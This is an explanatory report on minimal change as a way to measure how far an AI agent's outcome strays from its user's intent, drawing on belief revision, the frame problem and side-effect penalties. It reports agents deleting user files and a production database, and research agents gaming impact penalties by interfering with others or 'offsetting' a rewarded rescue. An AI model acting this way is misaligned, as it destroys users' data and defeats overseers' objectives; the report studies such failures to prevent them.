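# Minimal change as a measure of how far an agent's outcome strays from intent

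## States, features and unintended changes

Minimal change is the principle that when one thing has to change, everything else should stay the same as far as possible. Logicians use it to work out what a person should believe after receiving new information, and what a robot may assume about a room after moving one object in it. AI safety researchers also apply it to agents (programs or robots that act on instructions), reasoning that the less an agent changes beyond what its task requires, the closer the outcome is to what its user meant. This comparison requires a way to measure the difference between two states of the world. Logicians have devised several such measures, which give different results even in very small cases.

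Even a routine request can lead an agent to destroy things its user wanted to keep. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Anthropic's Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Its task was to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. The damage had been worse in April at PocketOS, a rental management platform. A coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The outage lasted 30 hours and the company lost a significant amount of data. In both cases, the damage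 depended heavily on whether a copy survived.

### A folder to archive

In a small invented example with the same structure, an assistant program with access to an office's shared drive receives one instruction, to archive the project folder. Seven facts describe the situation: whether the folder is in the archive, whether a backup of it exists, whether each of three links to it works, whether a calendar entry about the project has changed, and whether the list of people with access has changed.

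Each of these is a *feature*, a fact that is either true or false. (Logicians call it an atom, and researchers in automated planning call it a fluent.) The list of seven features is the *vocabulary*. A *state* assigns true or false to every feature in the vocabulary, so seven features allow 2⁷ = 128 states. A state is a complete description of the world only relative to its vocabulary. If the assistant also empties somebody's inbox, the state in this example stays the same, because no feature describes the inbox. The two features with "unchanged" in their names are true when the entry or the list reads as it did when the instruction arrived.

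Three outcomes are possible besides the one the user intended, and all three archive the folder. Outcome X also breaks the three links, Y deletes the only backup, and Z deletes the backup and breaks link 1.

| Feature | Before | Intended | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived | false | true | true | true | true |
| Backup exists | true | true | true | false | false |
| Link 1 works | true | true | false | true | false |
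| Link 2 works | true | true | false | true | true |
| Link 3 works | true | true | false | true | true |
| Calendar entry unchanged | true | true | true | true | true |
| Access list unchanged | true | true | true | true | true |

To say how far an outcome strays, one compares it with a *reference state*, a state that counts as what was intended. The "Intended" column can play that part for now, though the choice is a stipulation and open to dispute. The *change set* is the set of features on which outcome and reference state differ. For an outcome o and a reference state r in the vocabulary V,

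D(o, r) = { f in V : o(f) ≠ r(f) }.

The change set is {link 1, link 2, link 3} for X, {backup} for Y, and {backup, link 1} for Z.

Comparing truth values cannot determine how bad the outcomes are. Suppose a colleague can repair a dead link in a minute, and the backup held the only copies of earlier versions of the files. The folder's owner would then call X a nuisance and Y a real loss. Z is worse than Y because it has everything wrong with Y plus a dead link.

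A *side effect* is a change the agent caused that the instruction did not ask for. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define this formally for classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. They write a state as the set of features true in it, so any feature missing from the set is false. A feature is a side effect of a plan if it was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in the goal. The negation of a feature is a side effect if the feature was true at the start and is false at the end. In outcome Y, "no backup exists" is a side effect, but "archived" is not, because the goal mentions it.

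In the folder example, the side effects and the change set are the same, but they can differ. If a colleague edits the access list while the assistant is working, that feature enters the change set even though the assistant didn't cause the change. If the assistant never archives the folder, "archived" also enters the change set, although it reflects an unfinished task rather than a side effect.

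Klassen and McIlraith add two refinements. The first separates necessary side effects, which every plan for the goal produces, from discretionary ones. If moving the folder killed the links whatever the assistant did, it would be odd to hold X against the assistant, so we assume that the archiving tool can redirect links and that the assistant could have reached the intended state. The second refinement concerns temporary changes. If someone leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning, the end state shows no trace of the hours the house stood open. Comparing end states misses this, so they offer a variant that adds up the distances from the initial state at every step.

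### What the instruction leaves unsaid

The instruction specifies only one of the seven features. A cautious user could add a condition for each of the other six (keep the backup, keep link 1 working, and so on), but a real office drive would need thousands of conditions.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify every such disruption beforehand. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on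 its task. The designer should have written something closer to "do the task, subject to common sense". They remarked in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem.

The frame problem dates from 1969 and belongs to logic-based AI. In its narrow form, it is the challenge of stating what an action does without also having to state everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a colour, and moving an object gives it a position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, classical logic yields its new position but not the obvious conclusion that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. This can be fixed by adding frame axioms, sentences that state which properties an action leaves unchanged,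 but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. An assistant with 100 commands and a vocabulary of 1,000 features would need close to 100,000.

Logicians handled unmentioned properties with a default called the common sense law of inertia, which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Nondeterministic Actions and the Frame Problem*, Boutilier and Friedman tie this default to how people talk. People naturally specify only the facts that change, so a reasoning system has to "fill in the blanks".

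A conference abstract, *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), turned the default into a minimisation. In its example, three of six blocks are on a table, and someone then puts block 4 on the table. A block is called abnormal if the event changed its position. Making the set of abnormal blocks as small as the facts allow leaves only block 4 in it, so the other blocks are where they were before. The abstract defines the difference between the two situations by "exclusive or", which picks out the cases where exactly one of them has the property, so this difference is the same as the change set.

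Boutilier and Friedman recall that Hanks and McDermott got anomalous predictions when they minimised change in the most straightforward way, and fixing this took years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Klassen and McIlraith place the avoidance of side effects in the same family of problems, in which a specification leaves something out and minimisation supplies it. But the default means something different here. In the frame problem it is a prediction about the world, which we can check by looking at the object in the garden. Applied to an instruction, it is a guess about what somebody wants, for example that a user who said nothing about the backup wanted it left alone. Amodei and colleagues defended the guess on the grounds that the status quo may already reflect human preferences, so disturbing it is more likely to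 do harm than good. They also noted that a side effect need not be avoided if everyone likes it. A user would not complain if the assistant happened to repair a long-dead link. For the six features of the folder example the guess is plainly right, and the remaining difficulty is measuring departures from it.

### From the nearest state to a score

Most of the candidate measures come from the logic of belief change. *Belief revision* means changing beliefs about a fixed world when new information contradicts them. For example, a clerk who believes that the folder has a backup, and then finds a reliable inventory listing none, has to give up that belief even though nothing on the drive has changed.

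*Belief update* means changing beliefs because the world has changed. If the clerk learns that someone deleted the backup this morning, yesterday's belief was correct but is now out of date. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished update from revision in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*. They classed the changes that a robot's actions cause as updates.

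Many methods for both operations rely on nearness between states. Given a new fact, they take the states in which it is true and keep those nearest to the states previously thought possible. The instruction can be treated as the new fact. "The folder is in the archive" is true in 64 of the 128 states. The nearest of these to the starting state is the one in the "Intended" column, where the other six features keep their values. It is nearest whether one counts the changed features, compares sets of them or adds up their weights (as long as every weight is positive).

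To score an agent, a measure must also compare states other than the nearest one, such as X, Y and Z, which are among the other 63. Measures that identify the same nearest state can rank these three differently.

### Penalising distance, and the trouble with descriptions

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed one remedy called an "impact regularizer", a penalty for changing the environment that is meant to steer the agent towards reaching its goal with few side effects. The simplest version subtracts from the agent's task reward an amount that grows with d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the present state s_i and some initial state s_0. Amodei and colleagues called this version "very naive", since the agent would also resist changes it did not cause.

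Classical planning assumes that only the agent changes anything, so the complaint has little force there, and Klassen and McIlraith adopted the proposal almost unchanged. In their definition, a plan minimises side effects if no other plan for the same goal ends closer to the initial state. They left the distance function d open. It may give a broken vase more weight than other changes, and it need not be symmetric, so breaking a vase could count for more than mending one.

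Amodei and colleagues also warned that, even with more refined versions of the penalty, the results may be very sensitive to the representation of the state and to the metric. They gave the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the state records the angle of its blades but stays the same if the state records only that the fan is on.

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, found a fault in a method by Ginsberg and Smith that stores knowledge as a list of sentences and, after an action, keeps as many of them as it can. In the example, a living room has a television on one ventilation duct, a birdcage on another, and a magazine and a newspaper on the floor. The list states the magazine's position directly, but the newspaper's position only follows from other sentences. When a robot moves the television to the floor, the method allows that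 the newspaper may have moved to the free duct but rules this out for the magazine, although both were on the floor. Winslett concluded that a minimal change in the description of the world need not be a minimal change in the world, and proposed comparing complete states feature by feature instead.

Comparing states removes the dependence on which sentences someone happened to write down, but the result still depends on the vocabulary used to describe the states. A note filed with the 1985 abstract gives an example from mechanics, in which a ball rolls along a circular track and reaches the end of it. The law of inertia wrongly predicts that the ball will keep circling if one describes it as moving in a circle, but correctly predicts a straight line if one describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed.

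The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an extreme example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of facts. Logic can represent those changes concisely, but "most things stay the same" still holds only for a suitable choice of features, and it is hard to state the principle that makes a choice suitable. An office has no reason to record fridgeons, but whoever sets up the assistant's vocabulary must decide whether a backup is one feature or one feature per file, and the fan example shows that such a decision can determine the result.

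### Three tests for a measure

The *redescription* test checks whether the measure still ranks the outcomes in the same order after the same states are translated, one to one, into another vocabulary. For example, one could replace the feature "link 2 works" with "links 1 and 2 are in the same condition". The new feature and the state of link 1 together determine whether link 2 works, so the translation loses no information. If the ranking still changes, it depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe the states.

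*Granularity* is how finely the vocabulary divides part of the world into features. The three links could be a single feature, "all links work", and the backup could be a hundred features, one for each file. Merging features can reasonably affect the scores because it loses information: "all links work" is false whether one link is dead or three. But the order of X, Y and Z should not depend on divisions unrelated to how much anyone cares about links or backups.

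The remaining test is *gaming*. A measure is gameable if it ranks a more harmful outcome as closer to intent than a less harmful one the agent could have chosen. A person who reads the scores afterwards can overrule an odd ranking, but an agent that chooses its actions by the score will take the more harmful course whenever that course scores better. If the assistant can choose among X, Y and Z, with the harms as stipulated, a measure passes on these three outcomes if it ranks neither Y nor Z closer to intent than X, and does not rank Z closer than Y.

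## Deciding what the outcome is compared with

So far we have stipulated that the "Intended" column is the reference state. In general, someone has to construct that state, and how they construct it can determine which outcome ranks best before anyone has chosen how to measure distance.

### Completing the instruction

The natural construction is the one that picked out the "Intended" column earlier, the nearest state to the start in which the instruction is true. Write s for the state that the assistant found, [g] for the set of states in which the goal g is true, and d for some distance between states. The reference states are then

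Ref(s, g) = { w in [g] : no v in [g] has d(s, v) < d(s, w) }.

This is belief update with a goal in place of new information. Lang showed in *Belief Update Revisited* that update is a special case of predicting the result of an action that gives no feedback. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) describe that action as making a given sentence true, which is also the task of an agent whose instruction is stated as a goal.

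Given a reference state r, the score of an outcome o is d(o, r). Minimal change is used twice, first to build r and then to measure how far o is from it, and the two steps can use different distances. Building r is uncontroversial if the assistant can archive the folder without changing anything else. But if the archive is nearly full, the best the assistant can do is either rename the files to make the folder fit, which breaks all three links (X), or delete the backup (Y). Counting changed features from the starting state, including the archiving itself, gives 4 for X and 2 for Y. Y therefore becomes the reference state and scores zero, although the owner would much rather have repaired three links. A better distance for scoring would not help, because every distance puts Y at zero from itself.

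One can also leave the goal out of the reference state and pay the agent for the task separately, as the impact regularizer does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, allow the penalty to run from states other than the initial one, for agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward:

total reward = task reward − β · d(present state, baseline state).

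The *baseline* is the state from which the penalty is measured, and β sets the penalty's weight relative to the task reward. β has to be large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, even though walking through it would save time, and small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks eggs. In the folder example, with the starting state as baseline and a count as distance, the intended outcome incurs a penalty of β and doing nothing incurs none, so the assistant will archive the folder only if the task reward exceeds β. The penalty for archiving is the same in X, Y and Z, so it doesn't affect their order.

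### The book and the magazine

When the assistant doesn't know which state it is starting from, it matters whether the instruction is treated as a revision or an update. Katsuno and Mendelzon illustrated this with an example that *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) retells. Either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and nobody has said which. A robot is told to put the book on the floor.

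Revision keeps whichever of the old possibilities fit the new sentence. One of them does, the state with the book on the floor and the magazine elsewhere, so revision yields that state alone. The robot would conclude that the magazine is not on the floor, which is absurd, since its order had nothing to do with the magazine. Update takes each possible starting state separately and moves it to the nearest state in which the book is on the floor:

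| Possible start | Nearest state with the book on the floor |
|---|---|
| Book on floor, magazine elsewhere | No change |
| Magazine on floor, book elsewhere | Both on floor |

Afterwards the book is on the floor and the magazine may or may not be, as common sense suggests. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes revision as selecting among the states already thought possible, and update as a transition from each of them. Update amounts to revising each starting state separately and pooling the results.

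Revision would have been right if a reliable witness had reported that the book was on the floor, because that report would have been evidence about where the magazine was all along. An instruction to act is a request for a change, so update suits it. In their chapter for Gärdenfors's collection, Katsuno and Mendelzon give the database command "increase Joe's salary by 5%" as one example of update.

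Under the wrong reading, the measure can miss real damage. Suppose the assistant can't inspect the drive, but knows from a log that last night a colleague either archived the folder and deleted its backup, or did neither. If the assistant treats "the folder is in the archive" as a fact it has just learned, it keeps only the possibility in which the backup is gone. The reference state is then identical to outcome Y, so the missing backup counts as part of what the user intended.

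In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern attribute much of the difference between revision and update to wording. "The book is on the floor" can change from true to false, but adding "at noon" fixes its truth value. They show that when every feature of the world is described with a time, update comes very close to revision applied to whole histories of the world. In the log example, including times prevents the mistake, because "archived when the assistant finishes" is no evidence about the state of the drive last night.

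### Several acceptable states

Update gives two reference states in the log example. If the colleague had already archived the folder and deleted the backup, nothing needs to change, and the reference state is the one that matches Y. If the colleague had done neither, the reference state is the "Intended" column. Suppose the colleague had done neither, and the assistant archives the folder and deletes the backup. This outcome is at distance zero from the nearest reference state and distance one from the farthest. The intended outcome is also at distance one from the farthest, because the two reference states differ on the backup.

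Neither rule distinguishes the harmless outcome from the harmful one. A separate comparison for each starting state does, because it pairs the actual start with its own reference state. It finds one unwanted change in Y and none in the intended outcome. This method requires a record of which reference state came from which start, and Friedman and Halpern point out that Katsuno and Mendelzon's representation does not include this record. In an office, whoever scores the outcome can often recover the starting state from the logs, even if the assistant could not see it.

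Several states can also be acceptable because the user is indifferent between them. If the user doesn't mind whether the assistant notes the move in the calendar entry, both versions are fine, and distance should be measured to the nearest acceptable state. Measuring to the farthest one would count at least one fault in every outcome.

Deciding what to compare the outcome with is harder when the user wants one particular thing and the assistant doesn't know which. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (Haret, 2021) gives a small example in which the two rules choose differently. The original example is about countries meeting emission targets, but the numbers also fit an assistant that is unsure whether its user wants four files (a, b, c and d) shared or none. Suppose the assistant can reach only three outcomes, one of which is sharing a, b and an unrelated file, e.

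| Files shared | Distance from "none" | Distance from "all four" | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a, b, e | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Minimising the nearest distance, as Dalal's revision operator does, leaves the first two outcomes tied. Minimising the farthest distance selects the third. Haret describes this as the best worst case, which is a sensible aim for someone forming a cautious belief but a poor one for an agent, because the third outcome shares a file that the user did not want shared under either reading. The tie under the nearest distance is more useful, since the assistant can at least treat it as a reason to ask the user.

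Haret's own proposal, *relative surprise*, subtracts from each distance the smallest distance from the same reference state to any available outcome. Suppose sharing nothing is no longer possible. From "none", the distance is 4 to sharing the four files and 3 to sharing a, b and e, and subtracting 3 leaves 1 and 0. From "all four", the distances stay at 0 and 3. The worst case is now 1 for sharing the four files and 3 for sharing a, b and e, so the rule selects the four files. Minimising the farthest distance without the subtraction would still select a, b and e. Haret compares the rule to minimising maximum regret in decision theory. When applied to an agent, the rule counts only the distance that the agent could have avoided, much as Klassen and McIlraith separate necessary side effects from discretionary ones.

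### What the update theorem guarantees

Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed eight postulates, U1 to U8, that a rational update operator should satisfy. U1 requires the new sentence to be true in the result. U2 requires that nothing change if the sentence was already true in every state thought possible. U3 guarantees that a consistent sentence has a consistent result. U4 makes the result independent of phrasing, and U5 to U7 govern how the results for related sentences fit together. U8 requires treating each starting state separately and pooling the results.

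Their theorem links these postulates to distances. An operator satisfies U1 to U8 if and only if there is a distance d such that, for every set K of possible starting states and every sentence g, the result of updating K by g is

the union of Ref(s, g) over all s in K.

The theorem requires only that d put each state at distance zero from itself and from no other state. Distances need not be symmetric, and some pairs of distances may be incomparable, so change sets can be compared by inclusion as well as by size. Konieczny also gives a version in which a ninth postulate replaces U6 and U7, so that any two states can be compared by how near they are to a given starting state.

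The theorem is a reason to look for a distance, but it barely helps to choose one. Even the *exact-match measure*, which is zero for identical states and one otherwise, satisfies the conditions. By that measure, all 64 states with an archived folder are equally near the starting state, so X, Y and Z would all count as intended.

Friedman and Halpern found strong assumptions behind the postulates. One is that an observation carries no information except that it is true. Their counterexample is a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston, and has probably also learned that Nepal has cable television. Instructions carry extra information too. A user who asks for the folder to be archived presumably believes that it isn't in the archive yet.

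Another assumption is that any state can follow any other. If an agent thinks Mr Bond may be dead and then sees him alive, it should discard the states in which he was dead, but U8 requires it to find a successor for each of them. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object to U3 for a similar reason, since we may want an update from "dead" to "alive" to fail. If an assistant is told to restore a backup and no copy survives, the construction still produces a reference state, but no outcome the assistant can reach will match it.

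Update also works only from the latest beliefs, without any record of how they were reached. In Friedman and Halpern's borrowed-car example, a woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors for a while and finds the car where she left it when she comes out. A little later she notices that the tank is no longer full. If her husband has keys, the obvious explanation is that he took the car while she was inside. But seeing the parked car gave her no reason to change her beliefs, so she still believed the tank was full, and under update she would conclude that the fuel vanished in the last few moments. An auditor reasoning the same way about a missing backup would blame the assistant's final step even if a colleague had deleted the file that morning.

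Friedman and Halpern proved that correct beliefs stay correct as long as each observation carries enough information about what changed. They thought this condition more plausible for databases than for reasoning about action. They also noted that other researchers had read the postulates as describing the action "achieve φ", as this report does, and had found them problematic under that reading. Either-or instructions are one known problem. The construction works well for a goal that fixes a single feature, as in the folder example, provided that nothing else changes in the meantime.

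### The starting state, or the state without the agent

Postulate U2 favours things staying as they are. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object that it leaves no room for transitory states, which give way to others without anyone acting on them. An office also changes while the agent does nothing, because colleagues edit files and scripts run overnight. One then has to choose whether to compare the outcome with the state in which the agent started or with the state that would have come about if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call the second of these the *inaction baseline*.

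A small grid environment shows how using the starting state as the baseline affects an agent's incentives. The agent walks to a goal square past a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the person can eat it.

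With the starting state as the baseline, the trained agent stopped the person from eating the sushi under two of the three distance measures. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. With the inaction baseline, it scored close to 1 under both measures, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing. The third measure is based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Under this measure, the agent didn't interfere, but only because it could never return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

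The same thing can happen on the shared drive if a colleague starts to remove a former employee from the access list while the assistant is archiving the folder. If the reference state is the starting state with the instruction made true, it contains the old list, and the assistant can match it perfectly by locking the list to block the removal. If the reference state is instead what would have happened without the assistant, again with the instruction made true, it contains the new list, and blocking the removal counts as a change.

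The inaction baseline has its own flaw. Suppose a nightly script deletes the backup of any folder outside the archive, and the user wants a folder archived to save its backup. If the assistant does nothing, the next morning the folder is unarchived and its backup is gone. Making the instruction true with as little other change as possible adds only "archived", so in the reference state the folder is archived and the backup is gone, which is again identical to outcome Y. An assistant that archives the folder and so saves the backup is counted as straying by one feature, and it could remove that difference by deleting the backup itself.

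| Case | Conduct, besides archiving | From the starting state | From inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague edits access list | Lets the edit through | 1 | 0 |
| Colleague edits access list | Blocks the edit | 0 | 1 |
| Script deletes backups | Leaves the saved backup alone | 0 | 1 |
| Script deletes backups | Deletes the saved backup | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of changed features, but comparing the change sets by inclusion or by positive weights gives the same order, because in each pair one set is empty and the other has one member.

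Krakovna and colleagues call the conduct in the last row *offsetting*. In their version, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have been destroyed. With the inaction baseline and several of the distance measures, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back. It did not do this under measures that penalised only irreversible losses, because lifting the vase was reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset.

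Their remedy is to compare each state with what would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the folder is archived, skipping the deletion would leave the backup in place, so deleting it now incurs a penalty. Some harm takes time to appear, as when an agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later. To catch delayed harm, they simulate what would happen next in both cases if the agent stayed idle, then compare the results. With this baseline the agent neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back, whichever distance they used. But it had a perfect model of its tiny environment to predict those idle futures, while an office assistant would have to guess what its colleagues and their scripts were about to do.

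Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A default of following the road would fix this, though they concede that this default is hard to define without referring to the task.

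### What the user expected

In both office cases, the better reference state depends on what the user thought would happen, which neither baseline records. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines intent in terms of such expectations. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. Together these constrain how much of its time the agent spends in those states, with later steps counting for less. For example, the expectation that the folder always has a backup pairs the states without a backup with "= 0".

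Unlike a goal, an expectation of this kind covers the states along the way as well as the last one. It also doesn't have to appear in the instruction. Users may leave an expectation unsaid because they think the bad state is impossible. For example, someone who believes the assistant has no permission to delete backups won't ask it not to delete them.

In this account, users choose an instruction (for Mechergui and Sreedharan, a reward function) that would meet their expectations if the world worked as they believe. When they are mistaken, following the instruction can defeat its purpose. In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but its supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that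 there may be no single "true" reward function to recover. The expectation that the agent ends up safe still describes what the supervisor wants, whichever switch leads to the safe state.

Completing an instruction by minimal change can go wrong when the user has a mistaken belief. Suppose a user says "move the folder to drive B", believing that drive B is the archive, when it is a scratch drive that the office wipes every week. The nearest state in which the instruction is true has the folder on the scratch drive, so an assistant that puts it there scores zero, the best possible score. Mechergui and Sreedharan would have the agent satisfy the user's expectation where it can and recognise when it cannot. Because the agent isn't given a list of expectations, their algorithm infers candidates from the stated reward and then questions the user. This takes some of the user's time but can reveal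 the mistake about drive B before the files are lost.

In the folder example as first described, nobody else touches the drive, so the starting state is the same as the state without the agent. Completing either one gives the "Intended" column, which is also what the user expects to find, since they know what the archive is.

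## Counting the features that changed

With the "Intended" column as the reference state r, the simplest score for an outcome o is the number of features in its change set:

count(o, r) = |D(o, r)|.

This *count measure* gives Y a score of 1 for the deleted backup, Z a score of 2 for the backup and one link, and X a score of 3 for the three links. A lower score means the outcome is closer to intent. For two strings of zeros and ones, this number is called the Hamming distance. Counting requires no information about what anyone cares about, and it can compare any two outcomes, though some tie. But here the order is wrong, because the folder's owner would much rather have X than Y or Z. The problem that logicians first used the count to solve helps explain why.

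### Widening a belief one flip at a time

In *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (1988), Dalal considered how a store of knowledge should change when new information contradicts it. Dalal wanted the revised knowledge to keep as much of the old as possible. Another of Dalal's principles, fairness, rules out choosing arbitrarily between equally good revisions.

The smallest possible change to a state is to flip one feature from true to false or back. Dalal allowed a flip of any feature, so as not to be "biased in favor of any single atom". An operator g collects the states that at most one flip can reach from a state w:

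g(w) = { v : v and w differ on at most one feature }.

Applied to a set of states, g returns every state within one flip of any member. Revision then starts from the set of states that the old knowledge allows, and repeats two steps:

1. If the new information is true in some of the states in the set, keep those states, discard the rest and stop.
2. Otherwise, widen the set by applying g, and go back to step 1.

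In Dalal's example, the old knowledge is "a and b" and the new information is "not a or not b". The set starts with only the state in which both are true, where the new information is false. One widening adds the two states in which only one of them is true. The new information holds in both states, so the procedure stops, and the revised knowledge is that exactly one of a and b is true. The state with both false also fits the new information, but it is two flips away, so the procedure stops before reaching it.

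Suppose a stands for "the backup exists" and b for "link 1 works". A clerk who believes both and then learns that at least one is false would conclude that exactly one is false, without guessing which. Dalal's method reaches this conclusion too. Dalal compared it with four earlier methods, which all keep only the new information when the database stores "a and b" as one sentence, so they leave open the possibility that both are false. Two of the four give Dalal's answer if the database stores a and b as separate sentences, although the content is the same. Dalal's method works on states, so it gives the same answer for both databases.

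A program can widen the knowledge without listing any states. It replaces each feature in the formula with "true" and then with "false", and joins all the results with "or". Replacing a in "a and b" leaves b, and replacing b leaves a, so the widened knowledge is "a or b". Combining this with "not a or not b" again means that exactly one of a and b is true. After each widening, the program must check whether the result is consistent with the new information. That check is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time.

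The number of widenings needed to reach a state is the number of features on which it differs from the nearest starting state. In the folder example, starting from the "Intended" state, the first widening brings the total to 8 of the 128 states, including Y. The second brings it to 29, including Z, and the third to 64, including X. Later papers usually define the operator directly by this distance, without widening. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) does so and applies the operator to machine learning.

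Forbus (1988) used counting for update in *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation*. His program works out what can happen in a kitchen with a tap, a stove and a movable pot when an agent moves the pot or turns a knob. It first finds the states in which the action's direct effects hold. It then removes those that would require a discontinuous change, unless this would remove all of them. Of the remaining states, it keeps those that share the most assumptions with the state before the action. If every state gives values for the same features, these are also the states in which the fewest features have changed.

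Forbus measures change from one particular state, as update requires. Dalal's operator is a revision operator, so it would give the wrong result for the robot's order about the book and the magazine.

The standard postulates don't favour counting over other measures. Dalal's operator satisfies the postulates for revision, but Haret points out that other operators do too, and strengthens the postulates into a list that only Dalal's satisfies. Switching between measures can also take only a small technical change. The framework in *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* reproduces Winslett's update when it compares sets by containment, and the methods of Dalal and Forbus when it compares them by size.

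### Equal features, added together

Dalal also applied the operator to diagnosis, in a case with the same structure as the folder example. A device malfunctions either because component b is faulty or because components c, d and e all are. Dalal's method reports only the first explanation, because it involves one fault rather than three. Reiter's theory of diagnosis, published a year earlier, reports both.

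Preferring one fault to three makes sense if all components are about equally reliable. Suppose that each fails independently with probability p, and that p is below one half. The chance that b alone fails, divided by the chance that exactly c, d and e fail, is then

p(1 − p)³ / p³(1 − p) = ((1 − p) / p)².

With p = 0.1 the ratio is 81, so a mechanic should check b first. Under these assumptions, ranking explanations by count also ranks them by likelihood. The assumptions are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the individual components.

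None of this applies to harm, because when the count is used to score an agent, the outcome is known and the only question is how bad it is. A count ranks outcomes by harm if every change does the same amount of harm and the harms add up. The folder example violates the first condition. Deleting the backup does far more harm than breaking a link, yet each adds 1 to the score, so breaking two links scores worse than deleting the backup.

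The second condition fails when the harm from one change depends on another. Suppose the drive held two identical backups, each with its own feature. Deleting one would do little harm, but deleting both would permanently lose the earlier versions. The count is 1 for either deletion alone and 2 for both, so the second deletion adds no more to the count than the first.

Counting also ignores whether a change is for better or worse. An assistant that fixes a broken link while archiving the folder scores 1, the same as one that deletes the backup. This is harmless in belief revision, because a flip in either direction departs equally from what somebody believed.

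Counting fails the gaming test on the folder example. It correctly ranks Y ahead of Z, since Z includes all of Y's damage plus a broken link, but it ranks both ahead of X, the least harmful of the three. If the assistant must choose among these outcomes by minimising the count, it will delete the only backup to avoid breaking three links.

### Planning for the fewest side effects

Planning researchers have built the count into programs that choose actions. Klassen and McIlraith call a plan *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer side effects. They find such plans by compilation, rewriting the problem so that an existing planner can solve it.

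The rewritten problem has two phases. In the first, the agent acts as usual, without penalty, until it reaches its goal. A special "end" action then closes this phase, after which no ordinary action is possible. In the second phase, the planner must mark every feature outside the goal with a tick if it has its original value or a cross if the value has changed. Each cross adds a penalty of 1, and ticks add none. The planner looks for the complete plan with the lowest total penalty, which is the one with the fewest crosses.

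The planner would archive the folder, end the first phase and check the other six features. Outcome X requires three crosses and three ticks, for a penalty of 3, and Y requires one cross and five ticks, for a penalty of 1. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues' *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that a plan with the lowest total penalty for the rewritten problem always begins with a plan that has the fewest side effects for the original one.

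The 2022 experiments compared these plans with ordinary ones on 12 problems. In one, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, which keeps a beaver and a raccoon away from those cells. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way. In the floortile problems, robots paint tiles that no robot can stand on afterwards, and in the storage problems, hoists move crates. The times below include the rewriting.

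| Problem | Side effects, ordinary plan | Side effects, fluent-preserving plan | Time, ordinary | Time, fluent-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 | 13 | 0.5 s | 21.0 s |
| Floortile-a | 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 19.7 s |
| Storage-a | 5 | 5 | 0.4 s | 8.3 s |
| Storage-c | 14 | 10 | 0.4 s | 7.9 s |
| Storage-c3 | 14 | 10 | 0.4 s | 213.3 s |

The number of side effects fell in 10 of the 12 problems and stayed the same in the other two. Storage-c3 is storage-c with two irrelevant duplicates of each object. The duplicates don't change the number of side effects, but the planner takes 27 times as long because it has to check off their features too.

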